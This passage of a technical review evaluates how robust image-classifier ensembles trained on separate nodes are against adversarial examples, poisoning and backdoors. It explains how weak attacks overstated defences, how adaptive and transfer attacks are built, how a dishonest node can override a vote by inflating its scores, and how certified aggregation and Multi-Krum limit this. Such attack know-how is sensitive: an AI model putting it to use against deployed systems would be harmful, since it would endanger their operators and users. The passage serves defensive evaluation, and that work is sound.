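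Two other teams tested their own ADP ensembles at the same ε and got similar results. Yang and colleagues measured 9.3% for three members, and *TRS* reports 9.0%. Neither team used the boundary attack, and both figures are close to what Tramèr and colleagues found before they added it.

The second ensemble used error-correcting codes. Each member learns a yes-or-no task in which about half of the ten classes count as "yes", so a cat might have the pattern 1, 0, 1, 1 and a dog 0, 0, 1, 0. The ensemble returns the class whose pattern is closest to the members' answers. An attacker has to change several answers at once, and the members' different tasks should make it harder for one change to the input to fool them all.

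The original evaluation of this defence gave 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 20% by simplifying the calculation that combined the answers and replacing the loss. They then ran a separate attack towards each of the nine wrong labels, with five random starts for each, and kept any image that succeeded at any step, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The third ensemble stored its members' weights and intermediate values at different numerical precisions, from full precision down to 2 bits, and took a majority vote. It too lost much of its claimed robustness. The three defences made their members differ in predictions, tasks and arithmetic respectively, and none of these differences was enough to stop an attacker who adapts.

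Some version of the underlying ideas may well improve robustness, which Tramèr and colleagues don't rule out, but a weak test can't show it. All thirteen defences claimed robustness against white-box attackers, but neither of the main studies on separate nodes makes that claim. A successful white-box attack on the nodes would therefore not contradict those studies' published results, though it would show how much the results depend on keeping the weights secret.

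### Why the first tests misled

Some attacks stopped too soon to search the full range of allowed perturbations. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, so no pixel value could move by more than ε in total. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point, so a pixel may need to move further than that. If ε is 0.01, a perturbation that starts at −0.008 must change by 0.018 to reach +0.010, but ten steps can change it by only 0.010. This may be why longer steps alone removed almost half of the apparent robustness.

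The short attack also overstated the robustness of the ordinary ensemble, which kept 23.4% accuracy in the original test. A similar ensemble kept only 1.1% when Yang and colleagues attacked it with 50 longer steps and five random starts. ADP still did better than the ordinary ensemble in their test, so the original ranking was right, although the size of the benefit was wrong.

Testing against many attacks doesn't make up for this if the attacks are alike. Three of the attacks in the ADP evaluation were variants of the same iterative method, and all three ran for ten steps. If one fails because it stops too early, the others probably will too.

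In other cases the gradient was useless. The error-correcting ensemble passed each member's score through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and then through two logarithms with another squeezing function in between. This is numerically unstable. At a raw score of 20, for example, standard single-precision arithmetic rounds the squeezed value to exactly 1, and the gradient computed from it is zero. An attack that follows this gradient leaves the input unchanged, even if a small change to it would fool the member. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

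Diverse members can produce a similar effect without any numerical fault. If two members' gradients have the same length and point in opposite directions, they sum to zero. An attack on the summed losses then has no direction to follow, even though a small step either way would raise one member's loss. Diversity Training in principle rewards opposed gradients, which is another reason to prefer the absolute cosine in *TRS*.

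Many attacks also optimise the wrong quantity, because they maximise the sum of the members' losses while the joint decision depends on the averaged outputs. Suppose that partway through an attack on an image of a cat, three nodes give "cat" probabilities of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.55. The attacker's next step could lower the first to 0.005 or the second to 0.35. With cross-entropy loss, lowering the first increases the summed loss more, even though lowering the second reduces the average probability more.

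| Possible step | Rise in summed loss | Fall in average probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| First node, 0.05 to 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.015 |
| Second node, 0.65 to 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.100 |

An attack on the summed losses can favour a step that mainly raises the loss of a node that is already wrong, while an attack on the loss of the averaged probabilities favours one that does far more to change the ensemble's answer. The more the members differ, the more often the two objectives conflict, so a diverse ensemble can seem robust because the attack uses a poorly chosen objective. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to target the whole defence, or something close to it, with a loss that always rises as the attack gets nearer to success.

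### Warning signs

Researchers can often spot these problems from implausible results, before anyone designs a better attack. The error-correcting ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where each pixel can change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every picture the same grey, so no ten-class classifier can do better than guess. The attack must therefore have missed altered pictures that would have fooled the ensemble.

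Tramèr and colleagues were also suspicious because ADP appeared to beat adversarial training at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%, but those figures come from different attacks. Under projected gradient descent, ADP scored 30.4% and adversarial training 32.8%. Without the random start, ADP scored 31.0% and adversarial training 27.8%. ADP was ahead under only one of the two attacks, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, though the suspicion turned out to be justified.

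A one-step attack should do less damage than a 50-step attack of the same size. A very large gap between them means that the one-step result says little about robustness. The white-box results in *TRS*, all at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, show how misleading it can be:

| Ensemble | One step | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 0.1% |
| Gradient similarity alone | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 10.5% |
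| TRS | 44.2% | 15.1% |

TRS ranks last among these ensembles under the one-step attack but first under the 50-step attack. A researcher who ran only the one-step attack would therefore have discarded the most robust ensemble and might have published the least robust one.

An attacker who has the weights should also do at least as well as one who doesn't. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for an eight-member ADP ensemble at ε = 0.02, where accuracy was 4.9% under a white-box attack but 0.4% under a transfer attack. They took this as a sign that ADP may hide gradients. Nobody can make this check on the separately trained ensembles, because there are no white-box figures for them.

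The earlier query results allow a rougher check. Seven i.i.d. nodes at a learning rate of 0.001 kept 67% of their labels under the transfer attack but only 29% after 500 queries. The transfer attack must therefore have missed harmful changes within the permitted range for many of the pictures that survived it.

### Stronger transfer attackers

A transfer attacker can improve the attack without learning anything new about the target. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that adversarial examples made with an ensemble of surrogates transferred better than those made with a single model. Yang and colleagues built surrogate ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks and attacked each ensemble with several methods and two loss functions, which gave 30 altered versions of every test picture. They counted the target as correct on a picture only if it labelled all 30 versions correctly.

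Under this test at ε = 0.03, five members trained with the gradient penalty had 33.3% accuracy, down from the 50.0% that Kariyappa and Qureshi reported for the same number and type of networks. The ordinary ensemble of five had 0%, down from 8.6%. The retrained ensemble was also more accurate on clean pictures (91.1% against 84.0%), so the stronger attack doesn't explain all of the difference.

When an attacker can submit several pictures, it is realistic to count the best of many attempts, but the main studies don't do this. Andreina and colleagues report separate results for their three attacks on seven tuned nodes, which left 77%, 74% and 73% of labels unchanged. The share of pictures that kept their labels under all three attacks must lie between 24% and 73%. It is probably near the top of that range, since the attacks are versions of one another and are likely to succeed on the same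 pictures. Adding a different kind of attack might lower the share much more.

Attackers can also improve their surrogates by matching the target's architectures. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this, although the experiments on nodes did not. They compared an ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks with an ordinary full-data ensemble of a ResNet-26, a ResNet-20 and three simpler convolutional networks, which they attacked using a surrogate ensemble with the same mix. The most successful attack left the mixed ensemble with 10.6% accuracy, compared with 8.6% for the uniform one. Mixing architectures gave almost no protection against an attacker who mixed them in the same way. This is consistent with the idea that good coverage by the surrogates cancels the benefit of varied architectures, although the mixed ensemble also contained weaker networks.

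### Surrogates trained like the target

In the most relevant test for separate nodes, the attacker copies the defence. Yang and colleagues repeated their transfer attack with surrogate ensembles trained by the same method as the target. The table gives the results for eight members at ε = 0.03 (close to 8/255).

| Ensemble of eight | Clean accuracy | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates with the same defence | White-box |
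|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4% | 0% | Same test | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Diversity Training | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | Not tested | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | Not tested | 40.8% |

DVERGE lost about half of its robustness when the attacker changed only how the surrogates were trained, still without access to DVERGE's weights. The loss was similar with fewer members, from 51.0% to 23.8% for three and from 55.0% to 26.7% for five. Much of DVERGE's apparent robustness had therefore depended on the attacker using ordinary surrogates, though a useful part remained.

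Adversarial training would almost certainly do better here, although nobody ran that test. An attacker with matching surrogates knows less than one with the weights, and the white-box attack left the adversarially trained ensemble with 48.9% accuracy. If that attack came near the worst case, accuracy under a transfer attack should be at least about as high. However, the adversarially trained ensemble's clean accuracy is 12 points lower than DVERGE's.

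Combining the two methods recovered 6 points of clean accuracy and slightly improved the result against ordinary surrogates, but it lowered white-box accuracy by 8 points. Tramèr and colleagues also found elsewhere that adding a new defence to adversarial training often left a model less robust than adversarial training alone. Organisations that train adversarially on their own shares of the data should therefore not assume that extra measures to make their models differ will help against every attacker.

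Copying the defence doesn't always help the attacker. ADP ensembles did slightly better against ADP surrogates than against ordinary ones. The difference was clearer at ε = 0.01, where ensembles of eight kept 32.5% against ADP surrogates and 21.2% against ordinary ones. A defence that makes a model hard to attack can also make it a poor surrogate, so copying it helps the attacker only when the benefit of matching the target outweighs this drawback.

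### Differences between members and resistance in each member

DVERGE also provides evidence on whether an ensemble is robust because its members differ from each other or because each one resists the attack by itself, which the experiments with nodes leave open. Yang and colleagues varied how much the method changes its training images. The table shows the results for ensembles of three members.

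| Largest change in training | Transfer between members | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against ordinary surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8% to 10% | 92.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.07 | 3% to 6% | 91.4% | 53.2% |

With the smaller changes, an adversarial example built on one member fooled another at most 10% of the time. The members were very diverse by that measure, but an attack from outside surrogates still defeated the ensemble on nearly every picture. With the larger changes, transfer between members fell by only a few points, while accuracy against attacks from outside surrogates rose by 49 points.

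A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Adversarial examples transferred less between members when the method used only the deep layers of each network than when it used only the shallow layers. But the shallow-layer ensembles were more robust to attacks from outside surrogates, with about 50% accuracy compared with 33% to 37%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the greater white-box robustness of the individual members.

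This fits the linear account, in which the damage depends on how closely the members resemble the attacker's surrogates. It also supports the view in *TRS* that DVERGE is essentially a form of adversarial training, since each member learns from images that exploit the other members' weaknesses. Yang and colleagues reject that description because the members can satisfy DVERGE's objective by using different non-robust features. Both effects may be present, but differences between the members can't explain the jump from 4.2% to 53.2%.

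An operator would not learn much about an outside attack by measuring how often attacks transfer between the separate nodes, because that rate could be low even if the nodes had almost no protection. Testing each node alone against the intended surrogates would be more informative.

### The case for a multi-surrogate attack

Andreina and colleagues argue that the Common Weakness attack is the suitable adaptive test because it searches for changes to an input that work on many kinds of model at once. An attacker who knows that the nodes use different architectures and settings, but doesn't know which, should look for such changes.

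There are good reasons for this. The attack succeeds against other defences and needs no knowledge of any particular node. In Zimmer and Karame's tests, it also completely defeats ensembles trained on the full data, so a separately trained ensemble whose labels mostly stay the same under attack has resisted a method that breaks ordinary models. An attacker who copied one node's settings exactly might do worse against the other nodes.

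But a strong attack isn't necessarily adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers proposing a defence often reuse an existing attack without considering how to change it for that defence. Tramèr's group recommends finding the few components that a defence depends on and attacking those. For ensembles trained on separate nodes, the measurements reported earlier show that these components are the small shares of the data and the small training steps, which produce nearly all the robustness, while varied architectures add little.

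Zimmer and Karame's ten surrogates differ in architecture but all use the default hyperparameters. They therefore vary what matters least to this defence and omit training at low learning rates, which matters a great deal. Andreina and colleagues do not name their surrogates, which may or may not have resembled the nodes. The multi-surrogate attack in both studies is a demanding general test, but neither study gives evidence that the attacker exploited the defence's distinctive features.

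An attacker could easily train surrogates on separate parts of the data. Under the experiments' assumptions, the attacker can already train surrogates on the public dataset. Dividing that dataset into seven parts takes no extra information, and in the federated experiments of Li and colleagues, a different random division worked about as well as the real one. The extra computation is also modest. Ten surrogates that each train on a seventh of the pictures process about 1.4 times as many pictures per epoch as one central model, while ten surrogates trained on the full dataset process ten times as many.

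The attacker also would not need to know the learning rate, because they could train surrogates at several rates and use them all in the same attack. The attack's cosine component preserves the contribution of a single similar surrogate, so one good match might be enough.

### How much the nodes might lose

The available evidence is not enough to tell how successful this attacker would be. If seven nodes at the default settings lost the same share of their robustness as DVERGE did, their robustness would fall from 63% to about 31%. This is only an illustration, because the two defences work differently and the studies count robust labels differently.

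The protection that Li and colleagues measured disappeared when the attacker also trained the surrogate on divided data, which is a reason to expect a large loss.

The result for ADP surrogates gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. Models trained at low learning rates have less smooth losses, so an attack on such a surrogate may end at a peak that no other model shares. Models trained on two nodes with small, separate shares of the data may also have little in common, even though both differ from an ordinary model in the same general way. The sharpness component of the Common Weakness attack looks for flat regions, so it should help with irregular surrogates, but it might not remove the problem.

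It is therefore possible that node-like surrogates would do no better than ordinary ones. That would be the best result the defence could hope for, because its robustness would then not depend on the attacker making a poor choice. Four sets of ten surrogates with the same architectures would be enough to find out:

| Surrogates | Data for each | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All pictures | 0.1 |
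| Small share | One seventh | 0.1 |
| Small steps | All pictures | 0.004 |
| Like the nodes | One seventh | 0.004 |

The target would be seven i.i.d. nodes at a learning rate of 0.004, which kept 70% of their labels against the ordinary surrogates. If they kept more than 60% against each of the four surrogate sets, and against a fifth that mixed them, the claim of robustness to transfer attacks would be much stronger. If the figure fell to 30% with the fourth set, comparing it with the second and third would show whether the data or the learning rate had misled the ordinary attacker. A full-data ensemble with similar clean accuracy should face the same five sets, since the earlier comparison found little difference between the two arrangements under ordinary surrogates.

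### What a white-box attack would probably find

A white-box attacker would need the weights of enough nodes to change the joint answer. Since the weights never leave the nodes, they are harder to obtain than those of a single central model. An operator who trusts all the nodes and worries only about outsiders might reasonably consider a white-box attack unlikely.

An ensemble trained on separate nodes would probably lose its robustness against an attacker who adapts. Yang and colleagues attacked ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight members using knowledge of their weights. At ε = 0.01 the ensembles still classified 1.1%, 1.8% and 2.8% of images correctly, and at 0.02 they classified none correctly. Separate nodes also train with the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which does nothing to push the decision boundary further from the data. A lower learning rate seems to bring the boundary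 closer, judging by the query attacks and the measured curvature.

The test would take little compute because it needs no new training. The attacker should maximise a wrong label's lead over the correct one in the averaged raw scores, which Zimmer and Karame's ensembles use to decide. The attacker should try each of the nine wrong labels from several random starts and continue until more steps make no difference. Yang and colleagues checked the effect of more steps on DVERGE and found that raising white-box steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

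Even a result of 0% would be useful. It would show how far the transfer figure overstates the distance to the nearest harmful change, and give operators a reason to protect the weights as carefully as the data. It would also matter to anyone whose service reveals a lot through its answers. Yang and colleagues warn that an outsider with only query access can recover some white-box knowledge of a model. They rely on adversarial training and ordinary computer security to cover that case.

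## Poisoned data and dishonest nodes

The attacks discussed so far change only the picture submitted to the finished model. An attacker who can reach the training data, or who runs one of the nodes, can interfere with training itself. Separate data help much more clearly against these attacks, because a poisoned picture on one node can't affect what the other nodes learn. Combined with a majority vote, this separation gives a provable guarantee. There is no such guarantee for the nodes' resistance to transfer attacks.

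### Three ways to corrupt training

In a poisoning attack, someone adds, removes or changes training examples so that the finished model makes mistakes. The simplest version, label flipping, changes only the labels, for example from "cat" to "dog".

A backdoor is a poisoning attack with a trigger. The attacker might add a white rectangle to the corner of some training pictures and label them all "truck". The model then works normally on ordinary pictures but classifies any picture with the rectangle as a truck. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as a car being green, as Lachnit and Karame (2025) explain in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*.

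A dishonest participant can do more than someone who can only poison data. In federated learning, the participant can train however they like and send the server any update. In a separately trained ensemble, they can skip training and send any answer for each picture.

### A guarantee from separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses separate training to defend against poisoning. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k partitions. For images, the function adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. One model trains on each partition and votes for one label. If two labels tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

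An example's partition must depend only on the example itself. If the operator assigned examples to partitions in turn, one extra example at the start would move all the others into different partitions and could change every model. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples in each partition and fix the random seeds, so that the same data always produce the same model.

Suppose label c wins with n_c votes, and the attacker inserts or deletes r examples. Each example belongs to one partition, so at most r models change their votes. In the worst case, they all switch from c to a rival c′. Label c still wins if

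n_c − r ≥ n_c′ + r + t

where t is 1 if c′ has the lower class number, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. Solving for r, and taking the most dangerous rival, gives the number of changes that the ensemble is certain to withstand:

ρ = (n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2, rounded down

If seven nodes vote 5 to 2 for "cat" over "dog", then (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5, which rounds down to ρ = 1. If one vote changes from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still wins 4 to 3, but if two change, "dog" wins 4 to 3.

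The tie rule doesn't affect that result, but it can matter in a closer vote. CIFAR-10 numbers "bird" before "cat" and "cat" before "dog". If four nodes vote for "cat", two for "dog" and one for "truck", changing one "cat" vote to "dog" produces a 3 to 3 tie. "Cat" wins that tie, so ρ is 1. If the two "dog" votes are for "bird" instead, the same kind of change produces a tie that "bird" wins, so ρ is 0.

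An altered training picture counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different partition. If each organisation holds its own data, the altered picture stays on the same node and affects only one model. The proof depends only on how many models change, so a ρ of 1 covers one node even if the attacker corrupts all of its pictures.

The operator can calculate ρ without knowing whether the data are already poisoned. If the trained ensemble has a ρ of 9 for some picture, any clean dataset that differs from the training data by at most nine insertions or deletions would have produced the same label, though that label may still be wrong.

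The guarantee can break on real nodes when organisations collect pictures from the same website and all pick up the same poisoned one. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) handles a similar problem by counting how many partitions one poisoned object can affect. If an ensemble is certain to withstand ρ poisoned pictures when each reaches only one node, it is certain to withstand only ρ/d, rounded down, when each can reach d nodes.

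Joint tuning is the other danger. In the search by Zimmer and Karame, results from the whole ensemble determine the settings that every node uses, so one poisoned image could in principle change all the models. Nodes that tune independently on their own data, as in the first experiment, avoid this problem, although independent tuning seems to add little protection against transfer attacks.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

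Certified accuracy at r changes is the share of test pictures that the ensemble labels correctly and for which ρ is at least r. The last column shows the number of insertions or deletions at which Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy is 50%.

| Partitions | Pictures in each | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of ensemble | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
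| 250 | About 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | About 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since clean accuracy is below 50% |

Nine changes are only 0.018% of the training set, and the ensemble's clean accuracy is about 25 points lower than an ordinary model's. Since ρ can't exceed k/2, more partitions allow a larger guarantee, but they also leave each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit. On MNIST, whose digits are easier to classify, an ensemble with 3,000 partitions still has a clean accuracy of 93.4% and certifies half the test images against 509 changes.

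*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the method comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, if the paper's conjecture is true and the members learn from data as efficiently as possible. Better results would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples to learn.

Seven nodes can have a ρ of at most 3, even when they all agree. This is useful against an attacker who controls one organisation's data, but not against one who can plant a picture on four nodes.

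The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels from its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, this version has a clean accuracy of 89.0% and certifies half the test pictures against 392 flipped labels. It isn't usable as it stands by organisations that can't share their pictures.

### Tighter certificates

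Levine and Feizi assume that a single poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many training labels must be flipped to change each model's vote to each of the other labels.

In the 5 to 2 vote, suppose the two "cat" nodes that are easiest to switch to "dog" need 12 and 15 flipped labels, and that no other answer could win with fewer flips in total. The attacker then needs 27 flips, so the certificate rises from 1 to 26.

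On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000, so many partitions are not always necessary. However, their models were strongly regularised and equivalent to infinitely wide networks. Levine and Feizi obtained a higher figure, 392, with different models, so the improvement holds only when the base models are the same.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model trained on partitions of it. Dividing the data makes robustness easy to prove, but it may not make the models harder to poison. The comparison covers only label flips and a few simple kinds of model, so it doesn't settle the question for the networks used on separate nodes.

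Another weakness of the original certificate is that it lets the attacker choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test picture, whereas a real attacker usually has to choose one set before training. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates the worst total damage that a single set can do across many test inputs.

### Why altered inputs escape the proof

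The proof works because each poisoned example reaches only one model. When a user submits an altered picture, all seven nodes receive it, so all seven votes may change. Training on separate data can make the nodes less likely to fail together, but the proof does not limit how many do.

The operator can still calculate ρ for an altered picture, but the result may not help. If an altered picture of a cat gets six votes for "dog" and one for "cat", ρ is 2, which guarantees only that two changes to the training data would not correct the mistake.

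A backdoor attack combines poisoned training data with a trigger added to the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the vote also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. A plain white rectangle usually does not fool them, but a trigger that is also an adversarial perturbation may, because it can work without any poisoning.

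*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) removes this condition by adding random noise to the input as well as dividing the training data. Its certificate covers a limited number of changes to the training data together with a limited change to the input. Certificates that rely on randomness can require a lot of training, though. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, far more than the organisations likely to cooperate.

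### What a dishonest node can do

Under hard voting, a dishonest node controls one vote. It receives each picture before it votes, so its owner can make it answer correctly in every test and then vote for "dog" on a few chosen pictures. In a 5 to 2 vote for "cat", if one of the five nodes does this, "cat" still wins 4 to 3. But an outside attacker then has to fool only one other node, rather than two, to change the result.

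Averaging lets one confident node outweigh several cautious ones, as in the earlier example with nodes A, B and C, and a dishonest node can do this on purpose. Suppose six honest nodes each give "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.40, while the seventh gives "dog" 1.00:

- average for "cat": 6 × 0.50 / 7 = 0.43
- average for "dog": (6 × 0.40 + 1.00) / 7 = 0.49

The service answers "dog", although hard voting would give "cat" a 6 to 1 win. One dishonest node can overturn the majority whenever the honest nodes' leads for "cat" add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.60. If each honest node had a lead of 0.80, the total would be 4.80 and the dishonest node could not change the answer.

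Averaging is safer than hard voting in some close votes. Suppose three honest nodes give "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, three others give "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.50, and a dishonest node gives "dog" 1.00. Hard voting picks "dog" by 4 to 3, but averaging picks "cat" by 0.58 to 0.38.

If the service averages raw scores, as in Zimmer and Karame's ensembles, a dishonest node can send a score of one million for "dog" and decide the answer, no matter how many honest nodes disagree. An operator who doesn't trust every node should at least convert each node's scores to probabilities before averaging. Hard voting gives a simpler guarantee, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most 3 points in the first experiment.

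### Merging weights instead of votes

In federated learning, a harmful update enters the one model that everyone uses. Plain averaging does not protect against this. If four participants propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a fifth sends −99, the average is about −19.

Robust aggregation rules are designed to limit this influence. Krum scores each update by its average squared distance to the n − f closest updates (including itself), where n is the number of participants and f the number who may be dishonest. It keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores.

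With f = 1 in the example, the honest updates score at most 0.035 and the dishonest one scores about 7,500. Multi-Krum with m = 4 discards the dishonest update, −99, and returns 1.05. A careful attacker would send a value much closer to the honest ones.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The proof assumes that fewer than half the participants are dishonest. It shows that the squared distance between the merged update and the honest average is at most a multiple of the honest updates' variance, so the limit is looser when honest participants have very different data. For seven participants, one of them dishonest, and m = 6, the smallest valid multiple is between 0.8 and about 3.3 by their formulas.

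This guarantee covers the weights, whereas the voting guarantee covers the label of a particular picture, and a small change in the weights can still contain a backdoor. Levine and Feizi explain that the relation between a deep network's weights and its answers is too irregular for an easy proof about labels. Federated learning does let participants learn from each other's data, so their shared model doesn't have to rely on a small fraction of the examples.

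### Honest participants' hyperparameters

Lachnit and Karame studied whether honest participants in federated learning can weaken backdoors by choosing better training settings. They trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and merged updates from ten participants in each round. They split the data unevenly with α = 0.9. The attack began after 1,000 rounds and lasted 200, and training then continued for 4,000 rounds without it.

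Backdoor accuracy is the share of pictures with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. The table shows how many percentage points the attacker's highest achievable backdoor accuracy fell when the honest participants changed one setting. There is one column for each of four recent attacks.

| Change | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
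| Passes through local data per round from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Training sometimes collapsed |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches help here, the opposite of what helps against transfer attacks, mainly because honest updates counteract malicious ones on the same weights. In a simplified case where the two groups' gradients are equal and opposite, attackers who make up 10% of participants prevail only if their learning rate is more than nine times that of the honest participants. When the honest participants take larger steps, the attackers must do so too, and very large steps eventually ruin the model.

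Lachnit and Karame recommend a learning rate of 0.15, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, a batch size of 32 and ten local passes per round. They tested these settings against attackers who tuned their own in response. With these settings and no other defence, Chameleon's backdoor accuracy during the attack fell from 72.3% to 12.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.7%.

A3FL was much harder to stop. Even with FoolsGold, another robust aggregation rule, its backdoor accuracy during the attack fell only from 95.0% to 72.8%. After the attack, its accuracy stayed above 50% for 8 rounds instead of 994. Good settings help honest participants erase this backdoor after the attackers leave, but don't protect users while the attackers are still taking part. Multi-Krum did little better against A3FL than plain averaging.

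Some of the reported gain comes from correcting an unrealistic test. In A3FL's original set-up, the honest nodes' learning rate dropped to 0.002 just as the attack began, which made the backdoor easier to plant and harder to remove.

Lachnit and Karame also claim that the recommended settings add little or no computation, because the model reaches 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. Fewer rounds reduce communication, but each selected participant makes ten passes through its data per round instead of two, so local training more than triples, from 494 passes to 1,640.

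All the experiments use image classifiers, although the effect of the learning rate also appeared with two other architectures and a second dataset. They don't show that high learning rates would protect a separately trained ensemble, where honest nodes cannot overwrite a corrupted node's weights. Separate nodes can also choose their hyperparameters independently, which federated participants cannot reliably do. When Lachnit and Karame let each participant draw its own settings at random, the merged model failed to learn in four out of six tests, with accuracy below 25%.
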